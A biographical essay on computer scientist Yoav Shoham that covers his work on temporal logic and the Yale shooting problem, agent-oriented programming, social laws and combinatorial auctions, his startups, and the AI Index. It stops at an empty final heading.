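# Yoav Shoham: his career from Yale and Stanford to AI21 Labs

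## The Yale dissertation on time and the first agent language

Yoav Shoham, born in Israel in 1956, is a computer scientist who has worked on logic, software agents, game theory and large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. He earned his first degree at the Technion in Israel and a doctorate at Yale under Drew McDermott, who worked on how machines could reason about time. He then joined the computer science faculty at Stanford, where he is now professor emeritus. Ariba bought one of the companies he founded and Google bought two. He also started the AI Index, a yearly report of data on AI research, performance, investment and use, and in 2017 he co-founded AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that builds language models. His honors include the Autonomous Agents Research Award (2008), the Allen Newell Award (2012) and the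 research excellence award of IJCAI, one of the main AI conferences (2019).

Shoham's doctorate was in computer science, but its subject, how a machine can reason about a changing world, belonged to logic. Stanford Engineering's faculty profile, *Yoav Shoham*, gives the year as 1986, while Coursera's *Yoav Shoham* gives 1987. The thesis probably dates from 1986 and the degree from 1987, since Shoham was still collecting comments on a draft in November 1986. MIT Press published the book, Shoham's *Reasoning about change*, in 1988.

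### The frame problem

The thesis belongs to knowledge representation, the branch of AI in which researchers write down what a system knows in a formal language, usually a logic, so that the system can draw conclusions. The leading advocate of this approach was John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, he held that people must understand a reasoning problem before they can build a solution to it, and that they come to understand it by describing it in logic. This argument applied even if the finished program did not prove theorems.

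This approach had trouble with change early on. Suppose a program has the facts that John woke up and then ate breakfast. In ordinary logic, it doesn't follow that John is still awake, because no axiom rules out that eating breakfast puts people to sleep. One can add an axiom that it doesn't, but then one needs similar axioms for John being at home, for the kitchen being warm, and for every other fact that each event leaves unchanged. With a hundred facts and a hundred kinds of event, that could mean close to ten thousand axioms just to state what doesn't change. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes called these "frame axioms", and the need to state them all is the frame problem.

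The natural rule is that facts persist unless something changes them. Classical logic can't handle this "unless", because adding a fact to a classical theory never removes a conclusion. So in the late 1970s and early 1980s several researchers, including McDermott and McCarthy, devised nonmonotonic logics, in which new facts can overturn a conclusion drawn by default. McCarthy's version, circumscription, handled persistence with one general axiom: a fact that holds before an event also holds after it, unless the fact is "abnormal" with respect to that event. The reasoner then assumes only as much abnormality as the axioms require.

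### The gun that unloads itself

Most people in the field assumed that this worked. In 1986 Hanks and McDermott tested it in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, using a case so simple that nobody could doubt what the answer should be. The case became known as the Yale shooting problem. A man, called Fred in later versions, is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while, and shoots him. The axioms state that loading makes the gun loaded, that a shot from a loaded gun kills, and that such a shot is abnormal with respect to staying alive. They contain nothing about waiting, so waiting should change nothing.

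Fred should be dead at the end, but circumscription doesn't yield that conclusion. After the loading, the gun either stays loaded until the shot or becomes unloaded during the wait. If it stays loaded, Fred dies, and his ceasing to be alive is the only abnormality. If it becomes unloaded, that is an abnormality too, but Fred survives, so it is the only one. Every version of the story needs at least one abnormality, and neither version's list of abnormalities contains the other's, so both stories are minimal. Circumscription supports only conclusions that are true in both, so it can't establish whether Fred is alive or dead.

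Hanks and McDermott got the same two outcomes from Raymond Reiter's default logic and from the nonmonotonic logic that McDermott had helped to invent, so the problem was not limited to circumscription. They traced it to the order in which one makes the default assumptions. If one starts at the beginning and assumes at each step that nothing odd happens, Fred dies. If one starts at the end, assumes first that the shot does nothing odd to Fred, and works backward, the gun must have become unloaded. People reason forward about such a story. None of the three logics could express that preference, because none treated earlier and later assumptions differently.

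### Staying ignorant for as long as possible

Shoham was at Yale at the time and read drafts of the paper. Hanks and McDermott took from him the term "chronologically minimal" for the stories one wants, those in which abnormality comes as late as possible. His own proposal, presented in *Chronological Ignorance* (Shoham, 1986) at that year's AAAI conference, went one step further by postponing *knowledge* of events rather than the events themselves.

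The extra step deals with the qualification problem, which is related to the frame problem. A struck match lights, provided it is dry, there is oxygen, nobody has coated the head in wax, and so on without end. No one can list all these conditions, let alone check them. A rule about knowledge doesn't require the reasoner to confirm each one. If the reasoner knows that someone struck the match at time *t*, and does not know that it was wet at *t*, it concludes that the match is alight at *t* + 1.

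To make this exact, Shoham used a logic with two operators. The formula □φ means that the reasoner knows φ: it is true in every course of history the reasoner has not excluded. The formula ◇φ means that φ is compatible with what the reasoner knows. Time runs in whole-number steps. A model, in this setting, settles what the reasoner knows about each moment, and one theory can have many models. Tın (1990), in *Computing with Causal Theories*, a master's thesis that builds on Shoham's, sets out the ordering among them. A model M₂ is *chronologically more ignorant* than a model M₁ if there is a time t₀ such that:

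1. for every plain sentence φ about times up to and including t₀, if □φ holds in M₂ then □φ also holds in M₁;
2. for at least one plain sentence φ whose latest time is exactly t₀, □φ holds in M₁ and fails in M₂.

(A plain sentence is about the world and contains no □ or ◇.) The comparison depends only on t₀, the first moment at which one model contains surplus knowledge, so what the two contain after t₀ makes no difference. A model of a theory is preferred if no other model of the theory is more ignorant.

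In general a theory might have many preferred models that disagree, or none. Shoham therefore picked out a class of theories that behave well, which he called *causal theories*. Every rule in such a theory has the shape

□φ₁ ∧ … ∧ □φₘ ∧ ◇ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ ◇ψₙ ⊃ □χ

where the φs are the things the reasoner must know, the ψs are the provisos that it must merely have no knowledge against, and χ is the conclusion. All the conditions must concern times strictly before the time of χ. Rules with no φs are boundary conditions, the given facts of the story, and there must be some moment before all of them. Two further clauses keep the rules from colliding. If one rule concludes something and another concludes its opposite, their conditions must be jointly inconsistent, so that they never apply together. And no theory may use a proviso in one place and its negation in another.

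Given this, finding the preferred model is almost mechanical. The procedure starts before the first boundary condition, where the reasoner knows nothing about the story, and moves forward one moment at a time. Every rule with a conclusion about the current moment has all its conditions in the past, which is already settled, so each rule either applies or does not. The procedure adds the conclusions of the rules that apply and nothing else, because with any further item the reasoner would know more at that moment than in a rival model without it. Since there is never a choice to make, the known plain sentences are the same in all preferred models. The models may differ in details that the reasoner knows nothing about, so the preferred model is called essentially unique. Finding it also takes little computation, because the procedure never has to guess, search or go back.

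Tın objected, however, that the procedure steps through every tick of the clock, so a long wait takes more computation than a short one even if nothing happens during it. People do not reason like that, and he proposed a modified class of theories that skips idle periods.

This resolves the problem of the gun. In *Situated nonmonotonic temporal reasoning with BABY-SIT* (1997), Tın and Akman write the story as a causal theory in which Mary loads the gun at time 0, when Fred is alive, and fires it at time 2. Loading the gun at time *t* makes it loaded at *t* + 1. Fred stays alive from one moment to the next if, as far as the reasoner knows, Mary is not firing and there is air. The gun likewise stays loaded if, as far as the reasoner knows, nothing empties it. At time 1 the gun is loaded and Fred is alive. Both are still true at time 2, because the reasoner doesn't know of anyone emptying the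 gun. Mary then fires, and Fred is dead at time 3. In the rival story, somebody or something emptied the gun at time 1. The reasoner would have to know that this happened, and no rule lets it infer that. It can therefore rule out the rival story by what happens at time 1, two moments before the question of Fred's death arises.

The rules for staying alive and staying loaded can look a lot like the frame axioms everyone had hoped to do without. They take less work than the old axioms, because one rule with provisos covers many events, but somebody still has to write a rule for each fact. Shoham saw the need for something more general. The journal version of the work, *Chronological ignorance* (1988), extends causal theories to "inertial" ones, which are built on the idea of a potential history, the way things would go if nothing interfered.

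### The stolen car

The method assumes that one reasons forward, from causes to effects. A standard counterexample requires reasoning from an effect back to its cause. You park your car at eight in the morning, come back at six in the evening, and find it gone. Any sensible person would say that the thief could have taken it at any time during the day.

Chronological ignorance gives a different answer. By default, a parked car stays parked unless somebody takes it, so the reasoner must know of a theft at some point before six to explain why the car is gone. Suppose one model has the theft at noon and another has it at the last moment before six. The two contain the same knowledge until noon, when only the first contains a theft, so the second is more ignorant and is preferred. The same argument rules out every other time before the last moment. The reasoner therefore becomes certain, without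 any evidence, that the car was stolen just before the owner returned.

This is not a causal theory in the strict sense, as a defender could point out. The observation that the car is gone conflicts with a persistence rule that concludes the car is there, and the clause against conflicting rules forbids such a pair. But then the well-behaved theories have no place for an observation that contradicts a prediction, and such observations are most of what makes people stop and think. *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, a 1989 conference paper, treats the two tasks as duals: projection works forward from a known start, while explanation works backward from something learned later. Shoham had an answer for projection, but even there his rule of thumb has limits, as Hanks and McDermott had noticed. If several years passed between the loading and the shot, we would no longer expect the gun to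 be loaded.

### McCarthy's comments and McDermott's change of mind

McCarthy read a draft of the thesis and wrote *Comments on Shoham thesis draft* (1986), which he called hurried. The comments are friendly and a little impatient. Shoham had defined his logic semantically, by ranking models, and had emphasized the contrast with logics defined by axioms. McCarthy thought the contrast unimportant, and to show this he rewrote chronological minimization as a single formula of second-order logic, much shorter than Shoham's definition, that could be used in proofs. He added that Shoham would be able to use a computer with decent logical symbols once he came to Stanford. McCarthy had not yet found a formula for chronological ignorance, which he liked but expected to be a special case of some more general concept. He disagreed with what the draft said about free will.

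Meanwhile, Shoham's adviser, McDermott, was losing faith in the logicist position in AI, which he attacked in "A Critique of Pure Reason", published in 1987. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, summarizes that position as the view that most reasoning is deductive and that logic is the proper theory of thinking. Reichgelt (1987), reviewing McDermott's paper, listed the people who had held the logicist position and ended with McDermott himself. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, compared him, not unkindly, with the disillusioned Communist and the defrocked priest.

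The shooting problem mattered to this change of mind, and the paper with Hanks already contains the objection that the logic was no longer contributing anything. Once somebody finds the right criterion for choosing among stories, in this case Shoham's, one can always write an axiom that encodes it, but the axiom is justified only by the criterion and adds nothing to it. On this view, Shoham had solved the shooting problem but left open the larger question of whether any general logic captures default reasoning.

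McCarthy replied in his *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), written before the critique appeared in print. He conceded that nobody had a formalism general enough for common sense, and that even toy worlds still posed serious unsolved problems. But he pointed out that nonmonotonic reasoning was less than ten years old, and that his own group had produced two new formalisms that dealt with Fred's death within months. He had no doubt that McDermott could come up with harder puzzles, and he expected the logicists to keep working on them. He called logic "the only game in town" and was willing to bet that anyone who built a rival able to express general common sense would end up reintroducing most of logic.

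McCarthy was right about the particular puzzle, but the next few years went rather badly for him on the general question. Erik Sandewall assembled about a dozen test stories and reported in 1991 that most of the popular nonmonotonic logics failed on them, so things stood little better than in 1986. Logic as such had not failed, though. In *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite*, Schubert (1994) worked through the same stories with almost no nonmonotonic reasoning. He wrote down what could have caused each change. For example, a gun stops being loaded only if someone fires it, unloads it or spins the chamber. If one also knows everything that Joe did, and he did none of these, one can deduce that the gun is still loaded. The same kind of axiom works for the car. If parked cars leave only when someone takes them, one can deduce that someone took this one, but not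 when. This method requires one to say that the lists of causes and actions are complete. Schubert thought that people often can say this, for practical purposes, about a small room and a short time.

### Programs with beliefs and commitments

At Stanford, Shoham turned from what a reasoner should conclude to how one might build programs that deal with one another. He coined the term "agent-oriented programming" in 1989 and gave the full account in *Agent-oriented programming* (Shoham, 1993). He opens the paper by complaining that people used the word "agent" in so many ways that it had lost its meaning, a complaint he made again in 2025 about a new generation of software. He defines an agent as an entity whose state one views as made up of mental components such as beliefs, capabilities, choices and commitments. Whether something is an agent therefore depends on how one views it. Even a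 light switch can count as an agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to. This description is coherent but not useful, because we already understand switches. For a robot or a large program, such a description may be very useful.

McDermott had warned AI researchers years earlier against giving impressive names to ordinary pieces of code, and Shoham took the warning seriously. He would call a component of a machine a belief only if there was a theory of belief with a clear semantics, the component could be shown to obey that theory, and the theory was of real use in designing or analyzing the machine.

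His modest theory has belief, obligation (which he also calls commitment) and capability. A decision is an obligation to oneself. Everything carries dates, often two, so that one can write that at time 3 agent *a* believes that at time 10 agent *b* will believe something about time 7. An agent's beliefs must be consistent with one another, and so must its commitments. It commits itself only to what it believes it can and will do, and it is aware of its own commitments. Beliefs and commitments persist by default. An agent drops a belief only when it learns a contradictory fact, and a commitment lapses when the other party releases the agent or when the agent finds it can no longer fulfil it. This is the frame problem again, applied to the agent's mental state, and Shoham remarked that the issues were "painfully familiar".

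One of his scenarios shows what the commitments are for. Calvin, a welding robot in a car plant, has promised Alfred ten car bodies by the end of the day. At a quarter past twelve, Brenda asks Calvin to weld four special orders. Calvin declines because this would conflict with its promise to Alfred. Brenda asks Alfred to release Calvin, and Alfred refuses. She then appeals to the program that coordinates the plant, which orders Calvin to weld two of her orders first.

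AGENT-0 was the first language for writing such agents, and Shoham kept it very simple. Agents exchange three types of message: one informs another of a fact, requests an action, or cancels an earlier request. An agent can also perform private actions, such as searching a database or moving an arm, and can undertake to refrain from something. A program lists the agent's capabilities and initial beliefs, sets the interval of its clock, and then gives rules for making commitments. At each tick the interpreter goes through a two-step loop:

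1. It reads the incoming messages and updates the agent's beliefs, then its commitments. It removes those that the agent can no longer carry out or that a message has cancelled, and adds whatever new ones the rules call for.
2. It carries out every commitment whose time has come.

Under the shortest rule in the paper, when anyone requests an action, the agent commits itself to that person to do it if it believes at that moment that the person is a friend. The programmer does not need to add "if you are able to" or "unless you have promised to refrain", because the interpreter checks both. A longer example is a program that acts as an airline clerk, for which confirming a reservation means committing to issue a boarding pass an hour before departure. When a customer asks for a seat, the program checks that the flight has one left and that it has not already promised that passenger a pass for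 another flight at the same time. It then makes the commitment and takes one seat off the count. Weeks later, at nine on the morning of a ten o'clock flight, the commitment comes due and, with the passenger present, the agent issues the pass.

Logic plays a different role in AGENT-0 than in the thesis. The agent's beliefs and commitments are entries in ordinary databases, and the logic states the properties that operations on them must respect. Having the agent work out its mental state by proving theorems would have been a natural alternative, but Shoham found theorem proving with several mental operators and time too daunting. To keep the database operations manageable, he severely restricted the language. Beliefs are single facts or their negations, with no "and" or "or" and no beliefs about other agents' beliefs, which makes checking for contradictions trivial. Agents are also "completely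 gullible," in his words, and accept whatever another agent tells them, discarding any belief that conflicts with it.

The main limit of AGENT-0 is that its agents cannot plan. An agent can commit only to an action it can perform directly at a stated time. One can ask the airline clerk to issue a pass, but not to get a passenger to New York by Friday and work out the steps itself. Lecture slides from the University of Auckland call this a severe drawback of what was in any case a prototype. They describe PLACA, a language from a 1993 doctoral thesis by Thomas, as an attempt to fix the problem by letting agents form intentions and send one another high-level goals. Shoham later developed a theory of intention, which influenced his calendar company, Timeful.

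Shoham also acknowledged that AGENT-0 agents have no desires. They keep their promises, but nothing in their mental state explains why they would make one promise rather than another, and their beliefs do not come in degrees. Economists had a developed theory of agents with preferences and uncertain beliefs, and in 1993 Shoham described it as a natural direction for extending the framework.

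## Game theory at Stanford and the companies sold to Ariba and Google

In Shoham's car plant scenario, Brenda got her special orders by asking Calvin, then Alfred, and finally the program that coordinates the plant. That is manageable with four agents. But a Stanford project called Gofer was meant to put about a hundred mobile robots in a new building, and members of the department would each program their own. If the robots had to negotiate whenever two of them met in a corridor, they would have time for little else, and a central controller would get more requests than it could handle. One programmer could in principle plan every movement in advance, but no single person would control all the robots, and the plan would have to be redone whenever someone added one.

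### Traffic laws for robots

Shoham worked on this problem with Moshe Tennenholtz, who had already explored the general idea with Yoram Moses. Their solution is based on traffic rules. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) defines a social law as a restriction that the designers fix before anything runs. Every programmer obeys it and can count on the others to do the same. If all robots keep to the right, for example, they avoid head-on collisions without having to negotiate.

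Their example is a grid of *n* rows and *n* columns, which can be pictured as the aisles of a warehouse. At each time step, a robot stays where it is or moves to a neighboring point, and two robots collide if they are on the same point. Robots receive destinations at random times. The law has to prevent collisions and still let the robots reach their destinations in reasonable time, so it can't ban all movement.

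A law can keep robots from colliding even if they can't sense one another. They all move constantly, at the same speed, along one closed loop that passes through every point of the grid, so the distances between them never change. But this leaves the programmer nothing to decide, and a robot has to go all the way round the loop to reach the point just behind it, which takes 9,999 steps on a 100-by-100 grid.

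A much better law is possible if each robot can see others one step away. It lays a coarse grid of one-way streets over the fine one, with neighboring streets running in opposite directions. At a junction, whichever robot arrived first goes first. A robot may turn only a few times before it leaves the streets for the block containing its destination. Inside the block, it drives along the bottom row, waits for a fixed time at the end, and then takes any shortest route to an exit point, so it can choose one that passes through its destination. All the robots in a block need the same number of steps from the waiting place to the exit point, so one that set out earlier is always nearer the exit than one that set out later, and the two can never meet.

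Under this law, a robot that would need *t* steps alone on the grid arrives within roughly *t* + 2*n* steps, provided that the number of robots grows no faster than the square root of *n*. A trip of length *n* can therefore take three times as long as it would on an empty grid. Nearly all the extra time is waiting, which a robot can do with its engine off, so a long trip takes hardly any extra energy. If the first step after a stop takes only, say, 1.5 times as long as an ordinary step, the designers can drop the waiting period, and trips then take about 1.5 times as long as on an empty grid. Shoham and Tennenholtz concluded that making robots accelerate quickly and with little energy might matter more than giving them a sophisticated way to communicate.

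### Why a computer struggles to find a good law

They had designed these laws by hand, but they also asked whether a computer could find a law from a description of what the agents can do and what they may want. In their general model, an agent has a set of possible states, and its actions take it from one state to another. A social law is a list of pairs (*a*, φ), each of which forbids action *a* in every state where condition φ is true. Some states are "focal", meaning an agent may start in one and want to reach another. A law is *useful* if, for any two focal states *s*₁ and *s*₂, an agent in *s*₁ has a lawful plan that is sure to take it to *s*₂, whatever the other agents lawfully do. A useful law therefore has to forbid enough to keep other agents from wrecking the plan, without forbidding so much that no plan is left.

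Finding a useful law is NP-complete. This means one can check a proposed law fairly quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists expect there isn't one. In the worst cases, the time known methods take grows exponentially with the number of states.

The proof shows that a fast method for finding laws would also solve a well-known logical puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*", and each letter must be set to true or false so that every clause is true. Shoham and Tennenholtz represent the puzzle as an agent that must pass through the clauses one by one. It can get past the example clause by performing an action called *x*, one called *y*, or one called not-*z*. But each action works only if the law forbids its opposite, so the agent can never rely on both *x* and not-*x*. Any law that gets the agent to the end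 therefore contains a solution to the puzzle.

Designers can tolerate this to some extent because they need to compute a law only once, before the robots start. Some cases are also easier. In practice, an agent's state usually has separate parts, such as a robot's location and the position of its arm, and only a few rules affect each part. A rule about shutting windows, for example, doesn't change where a robot ends up when it turns left. If there are few parts and only a few rules affect each one, a computer can find a useful law in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of states.

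The larger limitation is that everyone has to obey the rules. Shoham and Tennenholtz admitted that this assumption would be hard to relax, and asked how vulnerable such a society would be to rogue agents. The assumption is fair for robots in one university department but poor for programs that work for competing owners. The designer of a system for those programs needs rules that people want to follow out of self-interest. Finding such rules is a problem for game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

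### Auctions for bundles

Shoham's best-known work on such rules concerns combinatorial auctions, in which people bid on bundles of items as well as single ones. *Introduction to Combinatorial Auctions* (Cramton, Shoham and Steinberg, 2005) gives the example of a mobile phone operator that wants licenses in two adjacent cities. Its customers like to use their phones in both, so the licenses are worth more to it together than separately. In an ordinary auction, the operator might pay a high price for one license and then fail to get the other.

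Working out who has won is difficult. *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*, by Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham, gives an example with two items, *a* and *b*, and three bidders. Red bids 10 for *a*, Green bids 19 for both together, and Blue bids 8 for *b*. A quick method is to rank the bids by price per item and accept each one that doesn't conflict with an earlier choice. Red ranks first with 10, Green second with 9.5 and Blue third with 8. Red gets *a*, Green gets nothing because *a* is already sold, and Blue gets *b*. The total is 18, but selling both items to Green would have brought 19.

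With three bids, the mistake is easy to spot. In a larger auction, whether to accept Red's bid depends on what somebody will pay for *b*, which may depend on who wants *b* together with *c*, and so on. The auctioneer has to find the best set of bids that don't overlap, and each new bid doubles the number of possible sets. With forty bids, there are more than a trillion. This problem is also NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete ones, even if every bidder wants only one bundle.

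An auctioneer can settle for a good answer instead of the best one. Lehmann and colleagues rank the bids by price divided by the square root of the number of items, which puts Green first in the example, with about 13.4. With *k* items for sale, this rule always achieves at least 1/√*k* of the best possible total. That is only a tenth for a hundred items, but under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no fast method can guarantee much more. The rule did far better than its guarantee in the experiments Lehmann and colleagues cite.

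But approximation can also give bidders a reason to lie. In the standard design, which goes back to the economist William Vickrey, each winner pays what its presence costs the other bidders. If the auctioneer always finds the best allocation, nobody can gain by misstating what a bundle is worth to them. This can fail if the auctioneer instead ranks bids by price per item. Without Red, Green would have won both items, worth 19 to Green. With Red there, the other bidders get only Blue's 8. Red therefore owes 11 for something worth 10, and would have done better to bid 9, lose and pay nothing.

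Lehmann and colleagues replaced this payment rule with one that suits the approximate method. Red pays 9.5, the amount its bid had to beat. Red can't lower that price by changing its bid, so it has no reason to lie. The result holds only for bidders who each want one particular bundle. This is a severe restriction, though the bidders in a New Zealand sale of timber rights apparently came close to meeting it.

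Shoham also worked on finding exact answers faster. *Taming the Computational Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions* (Fujishima, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 1999) presented a search method that usually avoids considering sets with conflicting bids, and it found the best allocation quickly on synthetic data. He later helped build a public collection of test problems and train a program that predicts how long each algorithm will take on a given auction, then picks the fastest. By 2005, according to Cramton and colleagues, the best algorithms could often handle hundreds of thousands of bids, and auctions of this kind were already in use for London bus routes and truck freight. The worst case is still as hard as before, but it has turned out to matter less than the theory might suggest.

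### Teaching and honors

Shoham wrote the textbook *Multiagent Systems* (2009) with Kevin Leyton-Brown, his former doctoral student. The two also teach an online game theory course with the economist Matthew Jackson. Close to a million people have watched it, according to *About*, the biography on Shoham's website.

Shoham received the Autonomous Agents Research Award in 2008. In 2012 he and Tennenholtz shared the Allen Newell Award, which the computing society ACM and the AI society AAAI give jointly, for work connecting computer science with game theory and economics. He received AAAI's Feigenbaum Prize in 2017 and the IJCAI award for consistently high-quality research over a whole career in 2019. He is also a fellow of ACM, AAAI and the Game Theory Society.

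### TradingDynamics and Katango

While writing about auctions, Shoham also founded TradingDynamics, which sold software for running them. The company started in May 1998, and its software let businesses set up online auctions, exchanges and "reverse auctions", in which suppliers compete to offer the lowest price. Its chief executive was Kirk Cruikshank. The products seem to have been more conventional than the auctions in Shoham's papers, since Ariba's announcements of the purchase don't mention bids on bundles.

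In November 1999, Ariba, which made purchasing software for companies, agreed to buy TradingDynamics for stock worth about $400 million. TradingDynamics had about 50 employees and six customers, and its products had been generally available only since October (Ariba, 1999). The price reflected the internet boom as much as the software. Ariba completed the purchase on January 25, 2000 (Ariba, 2000).

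In 2010 Shoham founded a smaller company, Katango, with Thuc Vu and Michael Munie, who had both written papers with him at Stanford. He served as its chairman. Katango's iPhone app, released in July 2011, sorted a user's Facebook friends into groups such as family or former schoolmates, using their profiles and how they interacted with the user. Facebook introduced a similar feature that September, as Search Engine Watch's *Google Snaps Up Katango, Social Contact Sorter Meant for Facebook* (2011) pointed out. But Google had just launched a social network, Google+, whose users had to sort their contacts into "circles" by hand. Google announced its purchase of Katango on November 10, 2011, as Boulton (2011) reported two days later in *Google Corrals Katango to Automate Google+ Circles*. Some biographies mistakenly date the purchase to 2013.

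### Timeful and the logic of intention

In *Why Knowledge Representation Matters*, an article for the magazine of the ACM, Shoham (2016) argues that his third company grew out of philosophy. He traces it back to a paper on intention that he published in a philosophical logic journal in 2009. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque had written the best-known logical account of intention, drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman. Shoham thought their account's foundations were wrong and proposed an alternative closer to the databases of AGENT-0.

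In this model, a planner uses two databases, one for its beliefs and one for its intentions. Logicians already had a standard theory of the belief database, called AGM after its three inventors, which describes how to add a new belief while keeping the whole set consistent. Shoham added the intention database and required each database to be consistent both internally and with the other. Suppose I intend to swim on Tuesday and then learn that the pool is closed that day. My beliefs are consistent with one another, and so are my intentions, but my intention to swim conflicts with my new belief, so I have to reschedule or cancel the swim. In 2010 Shoham, Thomas Icard and Eric Pacuit formalized this as an extension of AGM.

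When Shoham applied for money to continue the research, the funder wanted to see possible applications. He realized that his calendar was full of intentions, but only rigid ones (meetings and events), and that it differed little from his late grandfather's. He started a project to build a calendar that could hold more flexible intentions. Jacob Bank, a doctoral student, soon led it, and the behavioral economist Dan Ariely joined. The three founded Timeful in 2013 with Bank as chief executive. They raised $7 million, according to Fortune (2015), and released the app in July 2014.

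Timeful was built around a data structure called the *intention object*. Each one described what the user wanted to do, when it could and should happen, how long it would take, and any conditions, such as a place or a tool. Users saw four kinds: events like a meeting, tasks like phoning the bank, habits like a regular jog, and bigger projects like a report. All four were the same type of object with different values filled in, so the software could weigh them against one another when they competed for the same hours.

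Shoham gives two examples of design decisions that the team took from the philosophical literature. Tasks in the app had a checkmark and events did not, which bothered the team once both were intention objects. Philosophers agree that intention involves commitment, so a person who intends to do something also undertakes to keep track of it and see that it happens. A phone call needs tracking because the person may forget to make it, but a meeting normally only needs to be put on the calendar. If the meeting has a goal that might not be met, the user can enter the goal as a separate task. The team therefore gave checkmarks to tasks, habits and projects, but not to events.

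The other decision was to require a time for every task. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, the basic statement has the form "I intend to read this book". Shoham objected that such an intention commits me to nothing in particular, since I never have to act on it at any given moment. His own basic statement gives exact hours, such as reading the book between two and four on Saturday afternoon, which one can then loosen to "two or three hours sometime this weekend". AGENT-0 had also attached a time to every commitment. Most to-do apps, Shoham writes, are "lists of shame", full of things people never do. Timeful required a date to do each task on or by. If the user gave only a deadline, the app put the task on the calendar in an earlier slot, and if a meeting later took that slot, the app moved the task.

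Shoham claims that "none of this would have happened were it not for KR", meaning knowledge representation. That is plausible as an account of how this company began, because the grant application that led him to the calendar was for research on the 2009 paper. But he also writes that the founders were driven less by the details of their research than by how badly people needed help with their time. He concedes that others could "possibly" have reached the same insights without philosophy, but replies that nobody did and doubts that this is an accident.

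That is rather weak evidence. A product may not exist for many reasons, and a designer who had never read Bratman could notice that meetings don't need ticking off. The argument is stronger for the intention object, where the philosophy does seem to have influenced the design. Calendars and to-do lists had long been separate programs, and the puzzle about checkmarks arises only when someone treats a meeting and an errand as the same kind of thing. The philosophy's contribution to the company's success is harder to judge, since Timeful also relied on machine learning and on Ariely's knowledge of how people procrastinate, and the only detailed account comes from a founder who had just sold the company.

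Google announced the purchase on May 4, 2015, ten months after the app's release. It did not disclose the price, which Globes' *Google acquires time management co Timeful* put at tens of millions of dollars. Google (2015) planned to use the technology in its calendar and its email app Inbox. At the time of the sale, ISRAEL21c's *Google grabs Timeful* described Shoham as a former Stanford professor. He signed the 2016 article as professor emeritus. He was still on the faculty when Google bought Katango, so he probably became emeritus between late 2011 and the spring of 2015.

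Shoham joined Google, a company known for machine learning, as a principal scientist, and published his defense of knowledge representation while working there. He granted that learning algorithms had succeeded where logic never did, such as in image recognition, but thought the field had moved too far toward them. A learning system needs features to learn from, and he argued that these won't always emerge without human insight, "unless you work for Google, and are only interested in cats". He was referring to a Google network that had learned to detect cats from unlabeled video stills. His argument has weakened since then, because large language models now learn their own features from raw text on almost any subject. Shoham left Google in August 2017 and later that year co-founded AI21 Labs, which builds such models.

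## Measuring AI: the AI Index and a test for machine understanding

In November 2017, three months after Shoham left Google, a team he had assembled published the first AI Index. Shoham (2017) explained in *Towards the AI Index* why he thought the field needed one. People were arguing about whether AI would eliminate jobs, worsen biases or concentrate knowledge and wealth unfairly. He didn't expect them to agree about such a fast-moving field, but he wanted the conversation to be "anchored in fact". Even people who worked in AI had trouble keeping track of the facts.

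The Index grew out of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI (AI100), which Eric Horvitz, a former president of AAAI, and his wife Mary had endowed three years earlier. AI100 publishes a review of the field every few years, but its director, the bioengineer Russ Altman, wanted data collected more continuously. According to Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* (2017), Shoham conceived the Index and recruited its steering committee: Ray Perrault of the research institute SRI International, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI. AI100, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese news service Toutiao funded the Index.

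### The first report and its vibrancy figure

The first report had at least 18 measures. Some tracked activity, such as the number of papers, course enrollments, startups and job openings. Others tracked technical performance, such as how well computers recognized images or proved theorems. Since 2000, the number of active AI startups had grown 14-fold and venture investment sixfold. Enrollment in Stanford's introductory machine learning course had grown 45-fold in thirty years.

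The team also tried to sum up the liveliness of the field in one number. As Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) describes it, this "AI Vibrancy Index" was exploratory and combined trends from academia and industry. It used three series: AI papers published each year, enrollment in introductory AI and machine learning courses at Stanford, and venture capital invested in AI startups. Papers, students and dollars can't be added together, so the team divided each series by its own value in 2000 and averaged the results:

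V(*t*) = ⅓ × [papers(*t*)/papers(2000) + enrollment(*t*)/enrollment(2000) + investment(*t*)/investment(2000)]

Every series therefore starts at 1. If papers have since tripled, investment has grown sixfold and enrollment ninefold, vibrancy is 6. It is also 6 if papers have grown ninefold, investment sixfold and enrollment threefold. A rise in enrollment can likewise offset a fall in investment, or a fall in investment can lower vibrancy while the other two series hold steady. VentureBeat noted that vibrancy and venture investment had both dipped slightly.

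The equal weights are questionable too. Enrollment at Stanford counts for as much as the research output of the whole field, so vibrancy could fall because Stanford ran out of places in its classes. The starting year also matters, because a series that starts from an unusually high value shows less growth afterward. In 2000 the internet boom that had made TradingDynamics worth $400 million was at its height. All three series measure activity, so vibrancy could rise for years without any AI system improving.

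Shoham acknowledged at the time that the report was very US-centric, needed a greater diversity of voices, and counted venture capital investment but not spending by governments or large companies. The team also cautioned that even when computers matched people at a particular task, they still lagged far behind in generalizing from specific information.

Shoham, Perrault and colleagues (2018), in *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report*, conceded that the first edition had been skewed toward North America, but they kept the vibrancy figure. A year later, Perrault, Shoham and colleagues (2019), in *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report*, used the name "vibrancy" for an online tool that compares countries on 34 indicators instead. They thought a single ranking would be tempting but unreliable, so they let readers set the parameters. Finland, for example, did well on AI education, India on the spread of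 AI skills, and Israel on private investment in startups per person. The tool doesn't establish the right weights, but readers can see how much the result depends on them.

### The Index in 2026

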